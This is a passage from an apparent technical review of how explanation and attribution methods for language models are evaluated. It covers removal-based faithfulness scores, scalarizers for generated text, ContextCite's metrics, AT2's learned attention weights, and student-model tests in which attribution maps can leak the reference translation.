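Removing a word also changes where the model attends, since the weights on the remaining words must still sum to one. To separate the two effects, Huang and Chan stored each model's attention on the intact text and reused it on the altered text. In this version of the test, attention ranked sixth of nine on sufficiency for Llama and fourth for Mistral, and random scores came last for both. They concluded that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output.

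Attention does better under ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan removed words in steps of 5% and measured how often the predicted label changed, averaged over three classification datasets. With Mistral, attention scored highest of all the methods, at 0.302 against 0.238 for random order. With Llama, it scored 0.276, close to the best score of 0.286 and above the 0.231 for random order. ReAGent, which was clearly best on the uncorrected soft scores, did about as well as random order on both models. That may be partly because Huang and Chan limited its search to 32 steps to save time, while Zhao and Shan allowed thousands.

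Other comparisons have used the uncorrected scores, including *Noiser* (2025), which applied them to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Without each method's average score, a reader can't tell how much the rankings in these comparisons depend on the number of words kept.

### Models with nothing to explain

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on models that could only guess. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with randomly assigned labels. For this check, each sequence was a random ordering of punctuation marks, so no token deserved to rank above another.

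The six explanation methods still favoured certain positions, and on BERT plain gradients did so much more strongly than the others. Neither the comprehensiveness nor the sufficiency scores reflected this. When Kamp and colleagues removed the top-ranked token, every comprehensiveness score was within 0.01 of zero, and when they kept only that token, every sufficiency score was within 0.07 of zero.

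A comprehensiveness score of zero correctly indicates that the token didn't matter, but a sufficiency score of zero normally counts as a perfect result. If a model gives "positive" a probability of about 0.5 for every input, it will do the same when the input is a single bracket, so any explanation of it passes the sufficiency test. Kamp and colleagues suggested using the two scores to check the model instead of the explanation, since values near zero on both indicate that the model learned no useful pattern from the data.

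The normalised scores divide by the effect of a blank input. This would make the problem visible, because that effect would also be close to zero, but such a small denominator makes the result unstable. In the earlier version of Huang and Chan's results, random scores reached a corrected comprehensiveness of 2.38 on yes-or-no questions with Llama, which means that removing some of the words changed the output more than twice as much as blanking all of them. Value zeroing scored 2.40 on biographies and no more than 0.40 on the other four datasets. The biographies score raised its average from 0.28 to 0.71, well above attention's 0.43, although attention scored higher on each of the other four datasets.

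## Scoring explanations of whole generated texts

The removal tests described so far mostly scored a label, a single next word or a pooled BLEU figure. A reader of a summary may want to know which sentences of the article led to it, so each article sentence needs one attribution score for the whole summary. To compute those scores, an experimenter must first reduce the summary to a number.

### Reducing a text to a number

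Gradients and erasure both measure a change in some quantity. For a classifier, that quantity can be a probability, but paragraphs can't be subtracted from each other. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a scalarizer to turn the text into a number.

One way to score an explanation is to alter the input and compute the log-probability the model assigns to the text it originally generated. Another is to generate a new text from the altered input and measure how similar it is to the original. The second method also works for commercial models that return only text. *ICX360* (2025), a software toolkit that includes the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, offers both.

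Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that the two options measure different things. Suppose a summary says that a gambling firm "had its licence suspended", but when one sentence of the article is removed, the model writes "lost its permit" instead. The log-probability of the original wording may fall sharply, while a measure of similarity in meaning hardly changes.

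The choice of number matters even for a single token. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the answers of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, to 120 questions. The quantity to be explained was the token's logit (its raw score before the softmax), its log-probability or its probability. Between these versions, the rankings of the prompt tokens had Spearman correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between log-probability and probability, although one always rises when the other does. Their gradients are related by

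$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p,$$

so at any one input they rank the tokens identically. But $p$ changes along the path over which integrated gradients adds them up, so the two sums give different weight to different parts of the path. Deleting tokens one at a time avoids this discrepancy, because the deletion that lowers a probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

### Six scalarizers compared

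MExGen, a system from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, removes a few sentences at a time from a document and turns each resulting output into a number using a function called a scalarizer. Its most successful version then fits a linear model to the results and uses each sentence's coefficient as its attribution score. MExGen splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process. The researchers compared six scalarizers.

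| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original output's tokens, given the altered input |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between one vector for the new text and one for the original |
| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by their vectors |
| BART | Average log-probability that a separate model gives the original text when it reads the new one |
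| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, adapted from an existing software library |
| Log NLI | Log-odds, according to an inference model, that the two texts imply each other |

The researchers applied the scalarizers to news summaries by DistilBart, a small summarisation model, and to answers by Flan-T5-Large about short passages. The scalarizers' rankings were related but not interchangeable. The average Spearman correlation between BERT and SUMM was 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the answers. Log Prob, the only scalarizer that uses the probabilities of the model under test, clearly differed from the rest. The cosine similarity between its attribution scores and SUMM's was about 0.61 in one setting and 0.78 in the other.

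SUMM is meant to replace Log Prob when a model's probabilities aren't available. For the summaries, however, BERT's rankings were closer to Log Prob's than SUMM's were, even though SUMM used DistilBart itself to score DistilBart's summaries, an advantage that a user with text-only access wouldn't have.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked parts of each article and measured the effect on the summary with BERTScore, log-probability and BARTScore. Under the last two, the best explanation was generally the one built with the same scalarizer as the test, so a method can gain an advantage just by using that scalarizer. Explanations built with log-probability did well under all three, which is a good reason to prefer it where a model's probabilities are available.

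The results for different attribution methods show a possible reversal. The researchers compared leave-one-out scores with PartitionSHAP, which scores clusters of tokens, on two sets of news articles. The figures are areas under the curve as the top 20% of tokens are removed, so higher is better.

| Articles | Summariser | Score | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBart | Log Prob | 14.1 | 10.7 |
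| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBart | Log Prob | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Leave-one-out wins both comparisons by Log Prob and loses both by SUMM. But the summariser changed along with the score, so either could explain the reversal. The summariser changed because Flan-UL2 was available only through a service that didn't return probabilities.

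The researchers also showed highlighted articles to 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company. With one attribution method, 55% thought that the BERT version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35% favored Log Prob. With the other method, the figures were 60% and 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, though, the result is evidence of plausibility, since the participants couldn't see what the model had used.

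### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) evaluated explanations of generated text with two scores based on the probability of the original response. The explanations give attribution scores to parts of the input called sources, which can be words, sentences or whole documents.

The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the experimenter removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

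$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k),$$

where $R$ is the response and $C$ the full set of sources. It resembles comprehensiveness, but with a whole text in place of a label.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) asks more of an explanation. The experimenter removes random sets of sources, and for each set adds up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the sources that remain. That sum is the explanation's prediction of how probable the response will still be. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual values:

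$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[p(R \mid C_1), \dots, p(R \mid C_m)\big],\ \Big[\sum_{i \in C_1} \tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in C_m} \tau_i\Big]\Big),$$

where $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the sets of sources left after each removal.

Suppose a summary has a log-probability of −4 when all four of its sources, A, B, C and D, are present. Removing A lowers the log-probability by 6, B by 3, C by 1 and D by 0.5, and removing several sources lowers it by the sum of their effects. Explanation X scores the sources 5, 3, 1 and 1, in that order. Explanation Y scores them 5, 4, 3 and 3, and explanation Z scores them 3, 5, 1 and 1.

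| Sources kept | Actual log-probability | X predicts | Y predicts | Z predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −5.5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| A, C, D | −7 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| A, D | −8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B, C, D | −10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| C, D | −13 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **LDS** | | **1.0** | **0.5** | **0.7** |
| **Top-1 drop** | | **6** | **6** | **3** |

X and Y rank the sources in the same order, so they have the same top-1 drop. Y has a lower LDS because Y overrates C and D, and so predicts that losing A matters less than losing C and D together. Z puts the wrong source first, which halves its top-1 drop, but its LDS is higher than Y's, so the two scores rank Y and Z in opposite orders. With $k = 2$, all three explanations have a drop of 9 because they all place A and B in the top two.

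The right value of $k$ depends on how many sources matter. In one *ContextCite* example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two of 98 sentences. If $k$ is 5, an explanation gets about the same score whether it ranks those two sentences first and second or fourth and fifth.

The LDS has no such cut-off, but it does not reflect how large the effects are. If the model wrote a text mostly from memory, removing sources barely changes the text's probability, yet the LDS ranks those tiny changes and gives them the same weight as large ones. In *ContextCite*, each random removal drops about half the sources, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs is more serious here than for a small top-$k$ removal.

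*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) also raises a problem with memory. If a passage states a fact the model has already learned, removing the passage changes little, so it gets a low attribution score even though it supports the answer. The two evaluation scores can't detect this problem because they also rely on removing passages. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the relevant documents and compared the rankings of passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They treat such low agreement as a failure of the attribution methods.

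How to interpret a lower score depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage, a faithful explanation should give it a lower score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and their two scores test only whether a source caused the statement.

Trinh and colleagues prefer to measure whether the model still answers correctly. Their score combines how much of the full context's benefit the top $k$ passages recover on their own with how much is lost when those passages are removed. Which method scores higher also depends on $k$. For Llama 3 8B, TracLLM beats ContextCite by 0.61 to 0.38 when $k$ is 1, but ContextCite leads by 0.56 to 0.53 when $k$ is 3.

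### Long outputs and surprising tokens

The top-$k$ drop uses a summed log-probability, so it tends to be larger for longer texts. These texts therefore have the most influence on an average over a test set.

A few tokens can also dominate the sum. One of DistilBart's summaries refers to a motorway, which the article calls the M54. Suppose a 60-token summary had used that name, and removing one sentence of the article lowered the probability of "M54" from 0.9 to 0.001. That token alone would lower the summary's log-probability by 6.8, more than the combined drop from the other 59 tokens if the log-probability of each fell by 0.1. A sentence that supplies a single name can therefore outrank the sentence that supplies the summary's main point. A similarity score might reverse the order, because one changed name may hardly affect a vector for the whole text.

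Dividing by length makes different outputs easier to compare, but it doesn't change how the sources rank for any one output, since it divides every drop by the same number. It also makes published figures harder to compare, because the averaged and summed versions of a metric can have the same name. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) computes a top-$k$ drop from the average log-likelihood. On one dataset, removing the top three segments gave drops of 0.80 to 0.92 for three attribution methods and 0.11 for random choice. If the average is per token, a drop of 0.9 on a 60-token text would be 54 in the summed version.

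*Jevidence* (2026) avoids an arbitrary scale by dividing the fall in the answer's probability when the top-ranked source is removed by the largest fall that removing any one source can cause. This suits short answers better than paragraphs. In the example with four sources, removing Z's first choice causes half of the largest fall in log-probability but 95% of the largest fall in probability, because the summary's probability starts at only 0.018 and removing either that source or the best choice takes it close to zero. *Jevidence* would exclude this summary, as it uses only questions where the largest fall in probability is at least 0.05.

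When the original text is rescored, the probabilities of later words also depend on the earlier part of the response, and averaging doesn't remove this effect. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about an American football match by writing that a player's shortest field goal "was 21 yards". Its next sentence lists his distances as 27, 21 and 25 yards. Removing the 21-yard goal from the match report should affect the first sentence's probability more than the second's, because the number is already in the response when the second sentence is scored.

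Nguyen measured how large this effect can be. When the model's own earlier tokens could receive attribution, they received 29% of it, compared with 25% for the question, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. These scores show only what helped to predict the next token, but a reader might take them to mean that the question hardly mattered. In Nguyen's translation example, "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from the source word "black".

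### Averaged attention and learned weights

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used the top-5 drop and the LDS to test attention. The usual approach averages the attention on each source over all layers and heads. Their method, AT2, instead learns a coefficient for each head:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, averaged over the generated tokens. If the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are all equal, this ranks the sources exactly as the plain average does, and training starts from there.

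The researchers trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples, blocking a random half of the input 32 times per example. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores correlated as closely as possible with the response's probability, transformed to stretch values near 0 and 1. The coefficients then stay fixed, so explaining a new text requires no further ablations.

They tested the method on two kinds of task, with 400 examples from each dataset.

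| Models | Task | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | Summarise or answer from supplied documents | CNN/Daily Mail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Trace the answer to the model's written reasoning, and to the context if there is one | DROP, Global Opinions QA |

AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients on the top-5 drop and the LDS, whether the sources were single tokens or whole sentences. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text. Averaged attention did particularly badly for Phi-3.5-mini. In *ContextCite*, it came close to the ablation method for some models but did poorly for others, so a good result for averaged attention on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

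In the football example, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The attention weights already contained the useful information, but the plain average obscured it and gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 picked out tokens related to the answer.

This supports attention more than the 2019 experiments did, but it doesn't show that an ordinary heatmap is a reliable explanation. AT2 needs ablations to learn how much weight to give each head, so it uses attention to predict the effects of removing sources with less computation, and those effects remain the standard for judging it. A head can also get a high coefficient without carrying the information itself, as long as its weights fall on sources that matter. Maiorca and colleagues found that even models with no attention pick out many of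 the same tokens as transformers.

Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned for tokens also worked for sentences. On HotpotQA, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and had the models answer again. The answers improved, and they improved more than when the researchers selected passages using averaged attention or 32 ablations. AT2 wasn't trained on correct answers, so this result is less circular than the top-5 drop and the LDS.

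Choosing heads doesn't always help this much. *RCStat* (2025) ranks heads with a statistic that needs no labelled attributions, and measures how often attention identifies the right passage. The best heads improved accuracy over full attention by only 3% on one dataset and 2% on another, while the worst heads reduced it by 61% on the first dataset. The plain average may be good enough to find a passage even when it poorly predicts the effect of removing individual tokens.

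Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a weighted sum of attention can't represent interactions, such as two sentences that each make the other unnecessary. They also acknowledge that attention can't distinguish between the words a model is considering, as Ding and colleagues had pointed out for translation.

### Text similarity or entailment

When a test of an explanation has the model write a new text, the result can depend on how the experimenter compares that text with the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, gave language models lists of facts and asked them to write biographies from those facts alone. Each attribution method then selected the facts behind a particular sentence. The model wrote one new biography from the selected facts and another from the rest,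 and the researchers measured how well each preserved the original sentence. The method's score is the difference between these two measurements.

They measured preservation in three ways. First, they used an inference model to test whether the new biography implied the original sentence (entailment). Second, they used an embedding model to find the highest cosine similarity between the original sentence and any new sentence. Third, they rescored the original sentence by its log-likelihood, without using the new biographies. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

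| Method of selecting facts | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME (linear model fitted to removals, text only) | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked to judge | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI (the researchers' own method) | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, asked to explain itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
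| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching picks the facts that share words with the sentence. Among the eight methods in the full comparison, it ranks sixth by entailment, second by cosine similarity and first by log-likelihood. LIME leads by both entailment and cosine similarity, but its advantage over Gemini is 0.011 by entailment and 0.268 by cosine similarity.

Rezaee and colleagues attribute the high cosine scores of these two methods to shared wording. If the selected facts contain the sentence's names and dates, the new biography will probably repeat them, and the embeddings will be similar. Without those facts, the names and dates disappear and the similarity falls. Cosine similarity can stay high when a sentence keeps most of its words but changes its meaning, as when "inaccessible" replaces "accessible". An entailment score should detect that change.

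Word matching's high scores may nevertheless be justified. The models were instructed to use only the listed facts, so a fact that shares a sentence's words is probably one that the model used. On a log-likelihood scale where the full prompt scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, the matched facts alone scored 0.92 and the remaining facts 0.20.

The entailment score, which the researchers call their gold standard, has a weakness of its own. The inference model distinguishes entailment, contradiction and a neutral relation, but the score drops the neutral option:

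$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{entail}}}{p_{\text{entail}} + p_{\text{contradict}}}.$$

If a new biography omits the content of the original sentence, the inference model might give entailment 0.02, contradiction 0.01 and neutral 0.97. The score would still be 0.67. Removing the right facts often leads to omission rather than contradiction, so the score could hide much of the effect of removing them.

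The results for attention in Gemma-2-9B point to the same problem. For methods that use a model's internals, the researchers selected every fact with a score above zero. Attention weights are positive, so this rule, taken literally, selects every fact and leaves none for the second biography. But that biography scored 0.859 for entailment with both raw attention and attention rollout. The researchers suggest that models can fill in missing facts from memory, but a model given no facts would have nothing to identify the person.

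## Testing explanations by training a second model

If an attribution method captures what a model does, its scores should help a second model imitate the first. To test this, the experimenter trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of the model under study, the teacher, with and without the scores. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the key assumption that a student trained with good explanations should match the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. Training lets the student adapt to altered inputs, which removal tests usually don't allow. But the result also depends on what the student can learn and on how much of the answer the explanation contains.

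### Predicting a word from two others

Li and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on explanation methods, built a test of this kind for translation. For each output word, an attribution method picks the most important source word and the most important earlier output word. A small network then learns to predict the translation model's own choice from those two words. The score is its perplexity on new text,

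$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log Q(\hat y_t \mid w_t)\Big),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the translation model's top word, $w_t$ the selected words and $Q$ the small network. These are the results for a German–English transformer, along with those for a cheaper test that masks the other words and reruns the original model without any training. Lower is better.

| Method | Trained network | Original model, other words masked |
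|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 54.3 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.7 | 193.4 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 196.9 |
| Gradient times word vector | 119.5 | 13,400 |

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the right word typically has a probability of 18%, and a perplexity of 13.8 means 7%. The test that takes less compute shows little difference between attention and the size of the gradient. It ranks attention higher on two of three larger datasets, whereas the trained network ranks the gradient higher on all three.

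Attention may be at a disadvantage in this test because its weights are the same whichever word the model chooses, while the other methods explain the chosen word. If the model could write either "material" or "everyone" next, prediction difference for "everyone" will probably select "alle", which makes the choice easy to guess. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines this problem as label leakage, which occurs when knowing that a particular method selected the words changes the label's probability, given those words.

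### Withholding the explanation at test time

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) guards against leakage by giving the student explanations only during training. Otherwise, a method could reveal the teacher's label by highlighting the first tenth of a review when the label is positive and the second tenth when it is negative. A student that saw the highlighting at test time would then score 100% without learning how the teacher classifies reviews.

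Their teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews, and each method marked 10% of the tokens. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which student and teacher agreed.

| Explanation | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| First or second tenth | 82.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
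| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

The BERT student learned to attend to the marked tokens, which might favour explanations made from attention. The LSTM student has no attention and learned to predict the marked tokens as a second task, yet explanations made from attention did well there too. But with 4,000 reviews, marking random tokens raised the LSTM's score by 4.7 points, so much of the 7.0-point gain from attention may have come from having a second task.

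Across all students, the rankings agreed only moderately with those from comprehensiveness and sufficiency (an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.39). LIME ranked first on both scores but was among the least useful methods for students. Pruthi and colleagues also used 30 crowdworkers as students, who studied reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's labels for other reviews. They scored 69% after seeing attention, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlighting, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

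Other tests do supply explanations at test time, including the one in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024). Whether a test does this can change its outcome. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a test in which a judge model reads the explanation while predicting to one in which a student model learns from explanations during training. For attributions put into sentences using a template, the improvements under the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated.

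### Giving attribution maps to a student translator

Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the student test to translation in 2026, supplying explanations in training and at test time. Their teachers were Marian-MT, a translation model with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. They gave the teacher a source sentence and its reference translation, then used each of eight attribution methods to compute a map with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. They rescaled each target token's scores to run from 0 to 1.

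The student had Marian's architecture but started untrained. It learned from 220,000 sentence pairs for each of German–English, French–English and Arabic–English. In each attention head, the researchers combined the map $E$ with the student's own scores $A = QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ before the softmax, in one of four ways:

$$A + E, \qquad A \odot E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E), \qquad E.$$

These add the map to the scores, multiply the scores by it entry by entry, average the two, or replace the scores with the map. At test time, the student received a new source sentence and its map, which the teacher had computed from the reference. The researchers scored the student's translation with BLEU and chrF.

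Multiplying by Marian's maps in the encoder gave these BLEU scores.

| Map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
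| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |

BLEU rose by up to 20.0, 28.8 and 27.9 points for the three language pairs, and chrF by up to 13.3, 17.5 and 14.9. Attention, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation gave the largest gains for every pair. Layer gradient × activation is the same calculation as input × gradient, applied to the encoder's last layer instead of its first, so the choice of layer alone made a difference of 3.4 to 4.5 BLEU.

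### When attention maps made translation worse

With mBART as the teacher, the result for attention in German–English translation depended on how the maps were fed into the student. The table shows the change in BLEU from a baseline of 26.1.

| Operation | Attention | Value zeroing | Layer gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | −1.1 | +17.3 | +3.8 |
| Average | −1.9 | +14.3 | −1.5 |
| Replace | −1.4 | +15.3 | +2.9 |
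| Multiply | +12.9 | +25.3 | +6.2 |

Attention ranks second of the eight methods when the student multiplies by the map and sixth when it adds the map. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that mBART's attention gives the last source token a high value for every target word, which leaves little contrast among the other source tokens.

The softmax suggests why multiplication helps. If the map replaces the scores, every score lies between 0 and 1, so after the softmax no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another. In a row of 20 tokens with one score at 1 and the rest at 0, the favoured token gets only 12.5% of the attention. If the map multiplies the scores instead, the student can learn large scores that magnify small differences in the map.

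A faithful map can still score low here. If mBART attends to the last token when it makes little use of the source, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model did, its map could describe the teacher accurately but give a student little help.

The researchers also put Marian's maps into the student's cross-attention, which seems the natural place for links between source and target words. Most combinations lowered BLEU. Replacing the cross-attention scores with attention maps cut German–English BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7, and the largest gain for any method was 4.7 points. Their main hypothesis is that the map's columns follow the reference translation, while the student generates its own. If the student adds one word at the start, every later column is matched to the wrong word. Rerunning the test with teacher forcing would check this, because it would keep the words and columns aligned.

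### How much of the answer is in the map?

The map's dependence on the reference is also a problem in cases where the scores went up. Take the reference "we want to make this material accessible to everyone ." Its map has ten columns, which can reveal the length of the translation. If the seventh column peaks on "verfügbar" and the ninth on "alle", the map also indicates the word order and rules out "we want everyone to have access to this material". A student that uses this information will score higher on BLEU, regardless of how the teacher produced its own translations.

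Song, Kim and Yoon (2021), in *AligNART*, show how much an alignment can contribute. Their system writes all the words of a translation at once, and it splits the task in two:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(A \mid x)\prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x, A),$$

where $A$ here is a word alignment. The system first predicts how many target words each source word produces and where they go, and then fills in the words. When the researchers replaced the predicted word order with the source order, German–English BLEU fell from 30.4 to 24.7. A student that receives a map of the reference gets much of the first step for free. The effect may be smaller in a student that writes one word at a time, because it can also use the words it has already written.

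One of Nourbakhsh and colleagues' sample translations illustrates the problem. The German sentence is "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", and the reference translation is "I thought that would be the end of it."

| Student | Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No map | I thought it was finished. | 9.9 |
| Marian, attention | I thought that would have an end to it. | 32.5 |
| Marian, value zeroing | I thought this might be the end of it. | 58.1 |
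| mBART, attention | I thought it would be the end of it. | 70.7 |

The first translation is good, and more natural than the second. It scores 9.9 partly because it is four tokens shorter than the reference, which gives a brevity penalty of 0.51. Nothing in the German favours "the end of it" over "finished", so the map probably helped the student recover the reference's wording.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that this can happen in classification. If an attribution method has access to the true label, the words it selects can predict that label better than the full input does. In their example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

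The translation scores look like a case of this. Song and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on 4.5 million German–English pairs, and it reached 31.4 BLEU. The student with maps trained on only 220,000 pairs and reached 45.8. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but better translation probably doesn't explain such a large lead.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their design is an oracle setting, and suggest that maps may help in the encoder because they make future information available to the whole sequence. They advise treating the scores as relative measures of explanation quality. But leakage can also affect the ranking of methods, because one method's maps may contain more information about the reference than another's.

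Their last experiment doesn't settle the matter. They trained another network, the Attributor, to reconstruct each map from the source and target sentences. The student gained more from methods whose three highest-scoring source tokens the Attributor recovered more reliably, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 for maps of the reference. The researchers conclude that a student benefits from what it can imitate. But a map that follows regularly from the two sentences may also make the target easy to recover. The correlation fits both accounts, and neither requires the map to describe the teacher's computation. Each correlation is also based on only eight methods, so a few strong ones can account for much of it.

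### Controls that could separate the two

The researchers also tried random and nearly diagonal maps, and both lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 4.2 points. This shows that the gains don't come simply from adding numbers to the attention scores. It doesn't show whether they come from information about the teacher or about the reference, because these maps contain neither, except perhaps the reference's length.

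A more useful control would be a map that contains correct alignments but is made without the teacher. An experimenter could run fast_align on the source and reference and give the student the resulting links. If the gain were as large as with attention, good alignment would be enough to do well on the test. A similar control would train a student to imitate Marian's translations using maps that mBART computed for the same sentences. Faithful maps of Marian should help more than equally sharp maps of another model.

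Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a control for written explanations that give away the answer. They first sort examples by whether the explanation leaks, meaning that a model can predict the teacher's answer from the explanation alone. They then measure how much the explanation improves predictions in each group and average the two figures with equal weight. If 90% of explanations leak and improve accuracy by 30 points, while the rest improve it by 2, the average over all examples is 27.2 points but the adjusted score is 16.

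This check wouldn't transfer directly to attribution maps. The leak comes from combining the map with the source sentence, and a grid of numbers alone can hardly identify the word "accessible", so most maps would pass as non-leaking. A better check might be to give the student only the reference's length, then its word order, and measure how much of the gain each reproduces.

The experimenter could also remove the leak by withholding maps at test time, as Pruthi and colleagues do, or by revealing one column at a time, computed from the source and the words already written. Attention allows the second option because its weights don't depend on the next word. A gradient method would have to explain the teacher's own top choice, which would still hint at that word but not at the rest of the sentence.

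### Matching the reference or the teacher

Reproducing a human translation differs from imitating the teacher, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Marian's own translations as the targets and computed new maps from them. They describe this version as a test of faithfulness.

| Language pair | Reference: no map → best map | Teacher's output: no map → best map |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 25.8 → 45.8 | 54.6 → 75.4 |
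| French–English | 27.0 → 55.8 | 53.4 → 83.0 |
| Arabic–English | 40.7 → 68.7 | 59.5 → 82.8 |

The methods ranked in much the same order, with attention and value zeroing again at the top. If the maps mainly contain information about the teacher, they should help more with its translations than with a human's. The gains in points were similar, but the maps did help more with the teacher's translations when the gains were measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. For German–English, the best map closed 27% of that distance for the reference and 46% for the teacher's output. But a model's translations tend to be more regular than a person's, so the same information about word order may help more with them.

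For weaker methods, changing the target could reverse the conclusion. In French–English, averaging input × gradient maps with the student's scores raised BLEU by 5.8 points against the reference but lowered it by 0.6 against the teacher's output. An experimenter with only the first result would have concluded that the maps helped the student, although they did not help it imitate the teacher.

In principle, using the teacher's output also removes part of the leakage. Jethani and colleagues point out that an explanation of a model's own prediction depends only on the input, and prove that such explanations can't on average beat the full input. If the teacher always gives the same translation for the same source, a perfect student could predict that translation and its map from the source alone. The actual students were far from perfect, so a map of the finished translation still gave them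 its length and word order, which they couldn't reliably predict.

### The reasons for leaving out COMET

Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not use COMET, partly because they regard the map as a memory that helps the student reconstruct the target. The aim is then to match the target's tokens, for which they consider BLEU and chrF sufficient. This is sound for testing how well the student imitates the teacher, because a good metric of translation quality would miss harmless changes of wording.

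But the same paper concludes from the agreement between BLEU and chrF that the gains "reflect genuine translation quality". Both metrics reward overlap with the same reference, so both would also rise if the map only revealed the reference's wording. If the aim is to reconstruct the reference, a higher score is evidence of reconstruction, but the claim about quality needs separate support.

Their other reason is that most of the segments are short and the datasets are modest in size, which can make COMET noisy. This is less convincing because they discarded sentence pairs with fewer than ten tokens and set aside 15,000 pairs for validation and testing, enough to average out much of the random error.

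COMET could have helped detect leakage. If BLEU doubled while COMET barely changed, the maps would mostly have supplied the reference's wording. CometKiwi would suit this better because it needs no reference. For the sample sentence, it should score "I thought it was finished" about as highly as "I thought it would be the end of it", although their BLEU scores differ by 61 points.

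## Why faithfulness tests disagree

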